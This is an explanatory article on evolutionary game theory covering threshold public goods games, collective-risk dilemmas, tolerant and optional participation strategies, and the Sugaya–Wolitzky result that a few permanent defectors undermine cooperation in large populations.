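Contributing is better only when exactly two others contribute, because the good then depends on that one contribution. Three contributors and two defectors are in equilibrium, since a contributor who dropped out would get 0 instead of 0.8, and a defector who joined in would lose 0.2 and gain nothing. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, showed that the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium in games of this kind. The contributors don't need to threaten retaliation.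 If they play repeatedly, though, they need a tolerance of at least 2, since a strict player would respond to the two defectors by withdrawing, and all five would lose the good.

Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor can't produce the good. The three contributors can be chosen in ten ways, and as in Taylor's game of Chicken, the payoffs don't determine who they will be.

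### The chance of being decisive

If players can't agree on who will contribute, each has to judge how likely a contribution is to be decisive. Suppose that groups form at random from a large population in which a share x contributes. A contributor always pays the cost c, and gains the benefit b by contributing only if exactly m − 1 of the other n − 1 players contribute. Contributors and defectors therefore do equally well when

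[(n − 1)! / ((m − 1)! (n − m)!)] × x^(m−1) × (1 − x)^(n−m) × b = c.

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose m − 1 contributors from the n − 1 others. In the example, the condition becomes

6x²(1 − x)² = 0.2,

which has two solutions, x = 0.24 and x = 0.76.

If fewer than 24 per cent of players contribute, most groups fall short of three contributors, so contributions are usually wasted and become rarer. Between 24 and 76 per cent, a player's chance of being decisive is more than 0.2, so contributing spreads. Above 76 per cent, most groups would have enough contributors anyway, so defectors earn more. This makes 24 per cent a tipping point and 76 per cent a stable point. At the stable point, 91 per cent of groups get the good. Players earn 0.75 on average, compared with 0.88 if every group had exactly three contributors, because some groups have too few and others have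 more than they need.

The same equation applies to a single group whose members choose at random. If each of the five contributes with probability 0.76, none can gain by changing their own probability. Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered refunding contributions when the group fails. They found that for each such equilibrium without a refund, there is one with a refund in which players contribute more on average. In the example, a refund raises the stable share only from 76 to 77 per cent, but it removes the tipping point because contributors pay only if the group succeeds. Contributing is then better even when few others do, although the advantage is tiny.

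### Higher and lower thresholds

The number of contributors needed affects both how easily cooperation starts and how far it spreads. With the same group size and costs, the condition gives these results:

| Contributors needed (m) | Highest possible chance of being decisive | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Groups that get the good at the stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none | 33% | 87% |
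| 2 | 42% | 6% | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | 42% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

When a group needs more contributors to produce the good, more people contribute once cooperation is established, but a larger share of the population has to contribute before cooperation can spread. If one contributor is enough, cooperation always starts, because a player in a group of defectors does better by producing the good alone.

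De Jaegher (2020) shows in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* that the effect of the threshold reverses when the cost of contributing is high. If the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the threshold is 3, the chance of being decisive is never more than 37.5 per cent, so contributing is never worthwhile and everyone ends up defecting. Lowering the threshold to 2 makes a stable population with 32 per cent contributors possible, and raising it to 4 makes one with 82 per cent possible.

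The reason is that a population can more reliably produce exactly the right number of contributors when that number is very low or very high. If half the population contributes, exactly two of four other players will contribute 37.5 per cent of the time. If three-quarters contribute, the number of contributors varies less, and it is exactly three 42 per cent of the time. De Jaegher relates this to an old idea that harsh conditions encourage cooperation. For example, when prey is larger and takes more hunters to catch, each hunter's participation might be more likely to matter.

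A high threshold still makes cooperation difficult to reach. At a cost of 0.4, the tipping point is 18 per cent with a threshold of 2 but about 68 per cent with a threshold of 4, so a population of defectors would need a very large shift to benefit from the higher threshold. De Jaegher also notes that simulations in which players interact only with neighbours have found the opposite pattern, with the most cooperation at intermediate thresholds. In those simulations, cooperators benefit from being near one another, which can't happen when groups form at random.

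In larger groups, a single contribution is less likely to be decisive unless the threshold is close to one end of the range. If a group of 100 needs 50 contributors, the chance is at most about 8 per cent, so contributing can be worthwhile only if its cost is less than about 8 per cent of the benefit. Palfrey and Rosenthal likewise found that equilibria in which players choose at random disappear as the number of players grows. Equilibria in which exactly the required number of people contribute still exist, but a large group would need some way to settle who contributes.

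### The collective-risk dilemma

Some groups contribute to avoid a loss instead of to gain something. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed an experiment on this problem in 2008, with climate change in mind. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each round. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they hadn't contributed, and the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Otherwise they lost what they had left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 per cent version, most groups in the original experiment missed the target, and only about half reached it even at the highest risk. (Researchers have since given the game to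 AI language models too.)

If all six players give an equal share, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each can expect to keep €4 on average at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. So the group clearly gains from reaching the target only when the risk is 90 per cent. Even then, the others can make up for only so many players who give nothing:

| Players who give nothing | What each of the others must give | What each of the others keeps |
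|---|---|---|
| 0 | €20 | €20 |
| 1 | €24 | €16 |
| 2 | €30 | €10 |
| 3 | €40 | €0 |

When the risk is 90 per cent, contributors do better by making up for two defectors than by giving up, but not by making up for three. When it is 50 per cent, making up for even one defector leaves them worse off on average than if nobody had contributed.

Players also have to decide whether to keep contributing when the fund is behind its target. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped because it made cooperative players more willing to put up with an accumulated shortfall, but it didn't change the behaviour of committed free-riders.

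Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, turned the dilemma into an evolutionary model. Each player either contributes a fixed share of an endowment or contributes nothing. If the group has too few contributors, everyone risks losing what they have left. The condition is the same as before, except that a decisive contribution now removes a risk. Contributors and defectors do equally well when the chance of being decisive, multiplied by the risk, equals the share of the endowment that contributors pay. For groups of six that need three contributors, with a contribution of 10 per cent of the endowment, the formula gives:

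| Risk of loss if the group fails | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 74% |
| 75% | 15% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 25% | none | none |

Below a risk of about 29 per cent, players never do better by contributing. Above it, a higher risk makes cooperation easier to start and more common. In a population of only 50, chance can also move the population past the tipping point. Santos and Pacheco found that at high risk, contributors are in the majority most of the time in such a population, however many there are at the start.

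Larger groups need a greater risk to sustain cooperation. If half the members must contribute, the minimum risk in a large population rises from about 23 per cent in groups of four to about 86 per cent in groups of 48. Santos and Pacheco conclude that regional climate agreements might work better than world summits. But in their model, a group that reaches its target protects its own members whatever other groups do, whereas a region that cuts its emissions isn't protected if the rest of the world goes on emitting.

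### When players don't know the threshold or the risk

Players can't easily tell whether they are decisive if they don't know how many contributors the group needs. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, considered groups of eight in which every threshold from 0 to 8 is equally likely. A player's chance of being decisive is then 1/9, however many others contribute. If contributing takes 10 per cent of a player's endowment, it raises their expected payoff only when the risk is above 90 per cent. If everyone knew that the threshold was 4, a risk of about 34 per cent could be enough.

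Uncertainty about the threshold can also help when the stakes are high. If failure means certain loss, contributing is always the better choice when the threshold is unknown, and everyone ends up contributing. With a known threshold of 4, the share of contributors settles at about 70 per cent, because players expect others to do enough. McBride (2003) found the same pattern in the game Palfrey and Rosenthal had studied. More uncertainty raises participation if the good is valuable enough and lowers it otherwise.

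Fernández Domingos and colleagues also let players pay to learn the threshold. Groups were more successful when the information cost a tenth as much as contributing, but less successful when it cost the same. Knowing the threshold is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, since it can only change whether that player contributes. When one buyer's information reached the whole group, cooperation started at lower levels of risk.

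Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, studied players who pay to learn the risk and contribute only if it exceeds their own limit. They call this limit a tolerance threshold, but it measures tolerance of risk, not of defectors. When the limit was low, these players increased cooperation and group success. When it was high, groups did worse than in a population of only unconditional contributors and defectors. Selection favoured these players most at moderate limits, although those limits didn't produce the most cooperation.

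In all of these models, the risk doesn't depend on how people behave. In the model from *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the risk and the cost of contributing change with the level of cooperation. Cooperation can last, but so can the worst case, in which everyone defects while both risk and cost are at their highest. A higher risk therefore doesn't necessarily lead people to start contributing again.

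### Permanent defectors and the tipping point

So far, every player could switch to whichever choice earned more. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, added "willed" players, who stick to one choice whatever it earns. If a fixed share of the population always defects, only the rest can ever contribute. If the rest make up a smaller share than the tipping point, everyone who can switch ends up defecting.

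In the example with groups of five, a threshold of 3 and a cost of 0.2, the tipping point is 24 per cent, so cooperation can survive until permanent defectors make up 76 per cent of the population. But the public good becomes much rarer before that point.

| Permanent defectors | Stable share of contributors | Groups that get the good | Share of the other players who must contribute to pass the tipping point |
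|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 91% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 68% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 80% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | impossible |

Permanent defectors don't change the final outcome if they make up no more than 24 per cent of players. That many players would have defected anyway, and the others contribute more often to make up for them. Huang and colleagues call this neutral substitution. Above 24 per cent, all the remaining players contribute but can't fully replace the missing contributions. Cooperation also becomes harder to start, because a larger share of the remaining players must contribute at the same time.

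The share of permanent defectors that cooperation can survive depends heavily on how many contributors a group needs. The limit is 94 per cent if a group of five needs two contributors, 55 per cent if it needs four and 33 per cent if it needs all five. When all five must contribute, a single permanent defector makes a group fail, so if 20 per cent of the population were permanent defectors, only a third of groups would succeed.

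Players who always contribute have the opposite effect. If they make up more than 24 per cent of the population in the example, the population can't get stuck in defection. Below that share, it still passes the tipping point only by chance, but Huang and colleagues show that the expected wait falls exponentially as the share of these players grows. Once cooperation is established, adding more of them doesn't raise the level of cooperation until they exceed 76 per cent, because the other players contribute less in response.

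Whether committed players can win over the others depends on the game having a tipping point. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, every player who can switch ends up defecting, however many permanent contributors there are. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) makes the same point about the linear public goods game. In a coordination game on a network, by contrast, 16 committed players changed the whole population's behaviour when they held the most central positions, but won over only a few others when they held the least central ones. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, also found a tipping point in coordination games, but in other games the effect of committed players depended on the network, the strength of selection and how players copied one another.

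Committed contributors also help more at some thresholds than at others. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, players could hunt hares alone or try to catch a stag, which took a minimum number of hunters in the same place. Players committed to the stag lowered the group's payoff when two hunters were enough, since the others could coordinate without them. When a stag took five or six hunters, each additional committed player raised the payoff. At seven or more, committed players helped only if there were more than a few of them.

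## Is it better to leave a group with too many defectors than to retaliate?

So far, contributors who faced too many defectors could respond only by withholding their own contributions, but in many groups they can also leave. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto, 2024) gives the example of two villages that share a bridge, where people can cross the river in their own boats instead.

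### What a contributor gains by leaving

In an optional public goods game, each player can take a small safe income, σ, instead of joining. Those who join share the pot, and a player who joins alone also gets σ. The safe income is more than the 0 that defectors get when nobody contributes, but less than the r − 1 that everyone gets when all contribute.

Take the group of five with r = 3 and one defector, and suppose that σ is 1. One of the four contributors has three possible responses:

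| Response | Payoff of the player who responds | Payoff of each other contributor | Payoff of the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep contributing | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Retaliate by defecting | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Leave | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

When one contributor leaves, each remaining contributor loses 0.15, compared with 0.6 if that player stays and retaliates, because a player who leaves also gives up a share of the pot. But the defector also loses only 0.15, so one player's departure is a weak threat. If all four contributors leave, the defector's payoff falls from 2.4 to 1.

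The safe income also limits how much defectors can take. A contributor does better by staying only if the number of contributors, k, exceeds n(1 + σ)/r. In a group of ten with r = 3, staying is better with up to six defectors if the safe income is 0, but only up to three if it is 1.

### Why the option to leave makes nobody richer

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, studied a population of cooperators, defectors and "loners", who always take a safe income. Players don't know who else is in their group and don't respond to each other's past behaviour.

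Cooperation survives because the group size changes. Players do best by defecting when most others cooperate, and by staying out when defectors are common. Once most players stay out, the few who join are in small groups, where contributing can be worthwhile. With r = 3, a player in a pair gets back 1.5 units for each unit they contribute. Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, but cooperators can earn more on average across all groups. Cooperators then increase, groups grow, and the cycle starts again.

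Over a full cycle, however, every strategy earns exactly σ on average. The formulas in Hauert and colleagues give these average shares for groups of five with a safe income of 1:

| Return factor (r) | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 46% | 1 |
| 4 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 1 |

Among the players who join, the share of cooperators averages σ/(r − 1), just low enough that joining is no better than staying out. When the public good becomes more productive, more defectors join and cancel the gain. The option to leave prevents a collapse into universal defection, but players end up no better off than if the public good had never existed.

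### Players who leave only when there are too many defectors

Loners stay out of the game whoever else is in the group. In Szolnoki and Chen's model, tolerant players pay a fee in every game to count the defectors before deciding whether to take part, and stay out only if there are more than they tolerate.

Because these players count before they contribute, they have an advantage over Joshi's conditional cooperators, who lose the first round to any defectors in their group. With a safe income of 1 and a fee of 0.04, a single tolerant player in a population of defectors earns 0.96, while the defectors earn 0, so tolerant players can spread no matter how rare they are. In the example from Joshi's model, players with a tolerance of 1 had to make up a third of the population before they could spread.

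Suppose tolerant players compete only with permanent defectors, in random groups of five with r = 3. With the payoffs in Szolnoki and Chen's model, the population settles at these points:

| Tolerance (t) | Tolerant players | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 93% | 7% | 1.80 |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 0.67 |

Strict players lose their apparent advantage once they have eliminated the defectors, because the fee no longer brings them any benefit. Unconditional cooperators, who don't pay the fee, then replace them, and defectors can return. Szolnoki and Chen found that in a randomly mixed population strict players died out at any fee above zero, leaving the cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners, with an average payoff of 1.

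With a tolerance of 1, a few defectors remain, enough to make the fee worth paying. An unconditional cooperator sometimes contributes alone in a group with two or more defectors, and these losses come to slightly more than 0.04 a game. If the fee were 0.1, unconditional cooperators would earn more than the tolerant players and start to spread. Szolnoki and Chen found that the population could then cycle between tolerant players, unconditional cooperators and defectors.

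Players with a tolerance of 3 accept so many defectors that they would be better off staying out of the group. Szolnoki and Chen compared different limits in random groups of five and found that a tolerance of 1 raised the average payoff most clearly.

### The same game with fixed neighbours

Szolnoki and Chen also placed the players on a square lattice, where each player and its four neighbours form a group of five. Everyone therefore belongs to five overlapping groups and adds up the payoffs from all of them. Players then tend to copy neighbours with higher totals. The simulations started with the strategies scattered at random over lattices of 160,000 to 41 million players.

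Fixed neighbours help cooperators even without tolerance, because cooperators form clusters and those in the interior don't meet any defectors. On this lattice, unconditional cooperators survive only if r is above about 3.75 when everybody has to play, but above about 2.19 when players can become loners. The loners still keep the average payoff low, and it rises substantially only when r is high enough for them to die out.

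Tolerant players did much better than loners on the lattice, and again a moderate tolerance worked best. Players with a tolerance of 1 could pay a fee almost as large as the contribution and still displace unconditional cooperators and loners. Strict players and those with a tolerance of 3 died out at much lower fees. In groups of nine, a higher tolerance sometimes gave the highest average payoff, especially on the lattice.

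To see how tolerant players win, Szolnoki and Chen surrounded an area of cooperators, defectors and loners with an area of defectors and players with a tolerance of 1. They set r at 2.7 and the fee at 0.15, let each area settle, and then let players copy others across the border. Unconditional cooperators spread into the outer area at first because they avoided the fee. Defectors followed and exploited them. Once the unconditional cooperators were gone, these defectors faced only tolerant players, who withdrew from any group with two or more defectors, and the number of defectors fell. Loners at the border also lost ground, since clusters of tolerant players earned more than the safe income. Eventually the inner area disappeared.

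Tolerance left fewer defectors than the loners' refusal to take part did. Loners give up all the gains from cooperation, while tolerant players keep most of them and withdraw only from the worst groups.

### Populations with several levels of tolerance

In 2016 Szolnoki and Perc let tolerant players with different limits compete with one another and with defectors, unconditional cooperators and loners. In randomly mixed populations of ten million, at most one level of tolerance survived. The surviving level usually rose with r, because a more productive public good can make up for more missing contributions.

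This agrees with the arithmetic for a single group. With a safe income of 1, a contributor in a group of five earns more by staying than by leaving if there is one defector and r is 3, or if there are two and r is 3.5 or 4. With three defectors, staying is better only if r is above 5, when the game is no longer a dilemma. On the lattice, too, the successful players had tolerances of 0, 1 or 2, and those with a tolerance of 3 always died out.

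For some settings, two levels of tolerance did better together than either did alone. At r = 2.97 and a fee of 0.35, a lattice of 40,000 players ended up with only defectors and players with a tolerance of 1. Szolnoki and Perc then added small patches of loners, unconditional cooperators and strict players. The loners and unconditional cooperators died out, but the strict players spread alongside the tolerant ones until no defectors were left. Strict players can beat defectors but lose to unconditional cooperators, who don't pay the fee. Players with a tolerance of 1 drove out the unconditional cooperators, so the strict players could eliminate the defectors.

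Without the added patches, a small population seldom reaches this outcome because the strict players usually die out first. For some settings, the outcome never appeared on lattices of 250,000 players but always did on lattices of 36 million. Szolnoki and Perc warn that simulations of small populations can miss stable outcomes for this reason.

The simulations don't include mutation, so a strategy that dies out can't return. Without defectors, everyone contributes and earns about 1.62 a game after the fee. A new unconditional cooperator would earn 0.35 more and probably spread, which would let defectors back in. The partnership between strict and tolerant players may therefore be less stable than it appears in the simulations.

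### Staying in the group and defecting

The strictest players did best in a version of the game where nobody could leave. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) used the same lattice with groups of five, but its conditional cooperators defect when too many of the others are permanent defectors. They know this in advance, and getting the information doesn't lower their payoffs.

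Strict players eliminated the defectors at every return factor above 1, even at r = 1.05, where full cooperation earns each player only 0.05 a game. According to a rough calculation in the paper, conditional cooperators need a return factor greater than their tolerance plus one to beat defectors, so players with a tolerance of 2 would need r to be above 3.

The strict players win at the borders between clusters. A strict player next to a defector defects in every group that includes the defector, so the defector gets nothing from those groups. The strict player still cooperates in groups further inside its cluster and earns something there. It therefore earns more than the neighbouring defector, who copies it. Defectors end up in isolated bubbles that shrink and disappear.

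The fee probably explains much of the difference between these results and those for players who leave. Strict players who leave can also beat defectors, but they then lose to cooperators who don't pay for information. In the 2012 model, information is free, so strict and unconditional cooperators earn the same once the defectors are gone. At high return factors, any level of tolerance can then take over by chance.

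Retaliation also looks better when players have no alternative to staying in the group. At r = 1.05, a safe income of even 0.1 outside the group would be twice what each player gets from full cooperation.

### Breaking up the group

Even without a safe income, leaving can help cooperators if it changes whom they play with next. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, studied players who always cooperate or always defect. In their model, if any member leaves after a round, the whole group breaks up, and its members form new groups at random with players from other dissolved groups. If no one leaves, the group stays together for a certain number of rounds on average.

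If players in pairs leave any partner who defects, the population can settle at 75 per cent cooperators when r = 1.5 and pairs otherwise last five rounds. If only mixed pairs break up and pairs of defectors stay together, it can settle at 97 per cent. Defectors who stay together earn nothing from cooperators and are not looking for new partners, so cooperators are less likely to meet them. Under this second rule, cooperators also need to make up only 3 per cent of the population to start spreading, instead of 25 per cent.

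Křivan and Cressman calculated the outcome of every possible rule for breaking up groups of up to ten players, and ranked the rules by the lowest return factor at which cooperators could survive. For groups of two to four that last five rounds if not broken up, the best rule keeps a group together only if everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Under this rule, cooperators in groups of four need a return factor of about 2 to survive, compared with 2.57 if only all-cooperator groups stay together.

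Larger groups need more tolerance if they don't last long. From five players up, the best rule over five rounds keeps uniform groups and any group with at least four cooperators, so a group of five can have one defector and a group of ten can have six. (A mirror-image rule, which keeps groups with at least four defectors, does equally well.) Large uniform groups rarely form by chance, so a rule that kept only those would break up nearly every group after one round. That rule becomes the best again if groups of five last at least 17 rounds, or groups of six at least 50.

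None of these rules leads to full cooperation when r is below the group size, and a population of defectors remains stable under all of them. The calculations also don't explain why defectors would stay together, since a defector surrounded by defectors would do better to leave and look for cooperators. Křivan and Cressman suggest that some people might prefer the company of others like themselves even when it costs them money, but they note that nobody has tested the prediction experimentally.

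### How much depends on neighbours, imitation and information

Fixed neighbours matter more for players who retaliate than for those who leave. Szolnoki and Perc argue that their strict conditional cooperators would fail in a randomly mixed population, where almost every group contains a defector. Under their payoffs, however, strict players still earn slightly more than defectors, because they get r − 1 in the few groups without defectors and 0 in the rest, while defectors who meet only strict players always get 0. But at r = 1.05, with half the population strict, the advantage is about 0.003 a game, which chance could easily outweigh. Szolnoki and Perc add that even on a network, the strict players' protection might fail if people often changed neighbours.

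Leaving doesn't require fixed neighbours, though players who have them can pay a higher fee. *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner's Dilemmas* reports a similar pattern for pairs without fixed locations. Players refused partners whose reputations fell outside what they would tolerate, and cooperation spread when their tolerance was moderate.

Who people imitate affects the stability of cooperation more than its level. In Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, members of two populations play the optional game together but copy only members of their own population. The cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners can then settle into a steady mixture, unless one population starts out dominated by a single strategy. The overall shares of cooperators and loners in this mixture are the same as in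 the original model, so the average payoff is still σ.

Tolerant players also need to know the number of defectors before they decide whether to join. If they could find out only by playing a round, a lone tolerant player in a group of five would lose 0.8 in the first round, because Szolnoki and Chen don't multiply a single player's contribution. The player could then leave for a safe income of 1 in every later round, and would still do better than the defectors if the game lasted two rounds. A player who could only retaliate by defecting would never make up the loss. These models assume that players count correctly. A tolerant player who mistook a cooperator for a defector might leave a good group.

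In Khatun and colleagues' model, the payoff from leaving can be positive or negative, and people who leave can add to the public good or damage it. In groups of five with r = 3, cooperation lasted only if leaving had a positive payoff and those who left did no damage. If they gained 0.5 but did serious damage, everyone eventually left. If they lost 0.5 and did serious damage, the population ended up either all outside or all defecting. Cooperation also disappeared if those who left added more to the public good than they gained themselves, because defectors could then exploit their contributions. A higher mutation rate only slightly widened the conditions for cooperation.

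The option to leave can help cooperators survive outside simulations. *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity in well-mixed bacterial communities* describes an experiment with *Pseudomonas* bacteria in which some produce a substance that their neighbours can also use, and others, the defectors, use it without producing any. In well-mixed cultures that favoured the defectors, all three types survived when a "loner" strain that relied on its own separate substance was added. The paper's model predicts that this happens only if the bacteria share their products locally enough.

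## Can cooperation survive permanent defectors in a very large population?

In a very large population, players may never meet the same partner twice, so they can't punish one who cheated them. If players can't recognise one another, a few permanent defectors can make cooperation impossible, however patient everybody else is. If each player carries a record of past behaviour, cooperation can survive for some payoffs, but players must choose carefully how many past defections to forgive.

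Two numbers, g and l, describe the payoffs if mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l. A player therefore gains g by defecting rather than cooperating against a cooperator, and l by doing so against a defector. On this scale, Axelrod's payoffs give g = 1 and l = 1/2.

### Contagion strategies

The economists Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) studied populations in which players meet in random pairs every round and see only what their current partner does. Under a contagion strategy, a player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everybody.

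A player who cheats a stranger will probably never face that stranger again, but the defection spreads. After one round there are two defectors, after two rounds four, and so on. Nearly everyone is defecting after about 13 rounds in a population of 1,000, and after about 24 in a population of a million. The cheater soon meets only defectors. Kandori and Ellison showed that this threat can sustain cooperation among rational players. The game needs to be long only relative to the logarithm of the population size.

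Contagion applies the strict rule to a whole population and has the same weakness. Kandori acknowledged that it punishes innocent players and that a little noise destroys cooperation completely. He suggested that this might be why such norms are rare. Ellison found a version that works even if every player has a small chance of defecting by mistake in each round, but pointed out that a single "crazy" player who always defected would undo it. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a permanent defector, the chance that a population contains none is 37 per cent for 1,000 people and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000.

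### Why it pays to copy a permanent defector

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no strategy, however forgiving, solves this problem. Economists call such results anti-folk theorems because they contrast with the folk theorem of repeated games, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for them than what they could guarantee themselves.

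The theorem covers games in which a player's payoff depends only on their own move and on how many others make each move. The linear public goods game is one example. Games between randomly paired strangers also qualify, because a player who cooperates without knowing their partner gives everybody the same chance of benefiting. Each player is either rational, meaning they maximise their own payoff, or a permanent defector. Nobody knows how many permanent defectors there are.

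Suppose there are d permanent defectors, and one rational player also decides to defect in every round. The others respond exactly as they would to d + 1 permanent defectors, so that player earns what a permanent defector earns in a population with d + 1 of them. In equilibrium, this can't be more than rational players earn by following their own strategy when there are d permanent defectors.

If d and d + 1 permanent defectors are about equally likely, whatever d is, one more of them hardly changes what a permanent defector earns on average. A rational player could always defect too, so rational players must earn nearly as much as permanent defectors. But a permanent defector earns more than a rational player whenever the rational player cooperates, so their payoffs can be nearly equal only if rational players almost never cooperate.

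This argument doesn't depend on the discount factor, so it holds however patient the players are. It also holds if everyone can see everyone else's moves. Watching for longer doesn't help players tell the copier apart, since it never does anything a permanent defector wouldn't do.

### How much difference one more defector makes

The theorem's strength depends on how well the other players can detect one extra defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this with Δ, the most that a copier can change the probability of any event that depends on the number of permanent defectors. For most ordinary distributions, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of permanent defectors.

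*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), an earlier version by Sugaya and Wolitzky, turns this into a limit on what rational players can earn. Their average payoff can't exceed

Δ × (1 + g) / (the smaller of g and l).

With Axelrod's payoffs this is 4Δ, which gives the following limits in a very large population:

| Expected number of permanent defectors | Δ | Largest possible share of the gains from cooperation |
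|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 5% |

With one expected defector, 4Δ is more than 1, so the formula doesn't rule out full cooperation. But if g and l are both large, the limit is close to Δ, which is 37 per cent. Very patient players can reach that level with contagion strategies, because 37 per cent is also the chance that there are no permanent defectors.

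The limit comes from uncertainty about the number of permanent defectors, and that uncertainty grows with the population even as their share becomes easier to predict. If each player has a 10 per cent chance of being one, a population of 1,000 has 100, give or take about 10, and a population of a million has 100,000, give or take about 300. In the larger population, the share is almost certain to be very close to 10 per cent, but one extra defector is even harder to notice.

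### No tolerance gets around the problem

As in the earlier group of fifty, a fixed tolerance deters a copier only if it exactly equals the number of permanent defectors. Δ is the highest probability of such a match that any fixed tolerance can achieve.

When ten permanent defectors are expected, a tolerance of 10 keeps cooperation going 58 per cent of the time, and a player who copies them ends cooperation in only 13 per cent of cases. With a tolerance of 20, cooperation almost never breaks down, but a copier ends it only 0.2 per cent of the time.

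Players can't do better with more elaborate rules, such as reducing their cooperation gradually as the number of defectors rises, or punishing some numbers of defectors and not others. Δ is the largest difference a copier can make to any event of this kind, so it limits what a copier can lose under every such rule.

The result also holds when some players are committed to other strategies, such as always cooperating, as long as the number of permanent defectors is still hard to predict. These players may keep cooperating, but rational players almost never will. The theorem applies to people who maximise their own payoff and would pretend to be permanent defectors if doing so raised that payoff. People who dislike cheating could still cooperate.

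### When the theorem does not apply

If everyone knows how many permanent defectors there are, the others can notice when one more player acts like one, as in the single groups discussed earlier. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that sufficiently patient players could then cooperate, even without knowing who the permanent defectors were, but they did not prove it. Their condition can also fail if everyone knows only that the number of permanent defectors is even, because a single player copying them would make it odd and reveal the deception.

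Players can also avoid the problem by forming smaller groups. Suppose each player has a probability ε of being a permanent defector, and opportunities to trade grow in proportion to group size. Under contagion strategies, very patient players in a group of N earn an average payoff proportional to

N × (1 − ε)^N,

which is largest when N is about 1/ε. If 1 per cent of people are permanent defectors, the best group size is about 100. Groups of 50 or 200 would earn roughly a fifth or a quarter less, and a group of 1,000 would earn almost nothing.

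More forgiving strategies make larger groups worthwhile. For a rational player never to gain by copying a permanent defector, however many there are, each additional defector must lower the level of cooperation by a fixed proportion. With Axelrod's payoffs, this proportion is at least a quarter. The best group size then rises to about 4/ε, where ε is the share of permanent defectors, or 400 people when that share is 1 per cent. Sugaya and Wolitzky think that strategies close to this limit exist but did not prove it.

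In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, even very patient people do better in groups of limited size, and the best size depends on how common permanent defectors are. This differs from the usual explanation for why people trust only those near them, which is that they meet others too rarely for future dealings to matter. Under that explanation, patient people could cooperate in groups of any size.

The theorem also requires all pairs to be about equally likely to meet. With Axelrod's payoffs, the published proof covers populations in which the most likely pair meets up to about 1.4 times as often as the least likely one. It doesn't cover populations in which people deal mostly with their neighbours.

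### What changes when players recognise one another

If players know who their partner is, each pair can play its own separate game with grim trigger. A permanent defector then loses the cooperation of each partner in turn, while other pairs keep cooperating. But this works only if a pair expects to meet again often enough. With Axelrod's payoffs, the earlier condition for grim trigger requires each pair to expect at least one more meeting, so in a population of 1,000 the game has to last at least 1,000 rounds on average.

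Players who are less patient need to learn about defectors from others. Without communication, they can learn only from their partners' behavior, which reveals very little per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is then impossible if the game is short compared with the square root of the population size, which is 1,000 for a population of a million. If players can talk before each move, the game needs to be long only compared with the logarithm of the population size, which is about 14 for a million people. Each player keeps a blacklist of people believed to have defected against a rational player, shares it with each new partner, and defects against anyone on it.

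Under contagion, players learn that someone defected but not who, so they punish everyone. Gossip spreads about as quickly and lets players punish the person responsible.

### Rewards are not enough

Recognising defectors helps only if other players can target them specifically. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) extended their theorem to games in which players can treat one another differently.

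In one example, players in a public goods game can also send money to anyone they choose, with one cent of every dollar lost in the transfer. Although contributors could reward one another and give free-riders nothing, almost nobody contributes in a large population with an unpredictable number of permanent defectors. Other players fund the rewards, so the rewards don't raise the average payoff. A player who neither contributes nor sends money always earns more than that average. Permanent defectors therefore do better than rational players on average, and the copying argument applies again.

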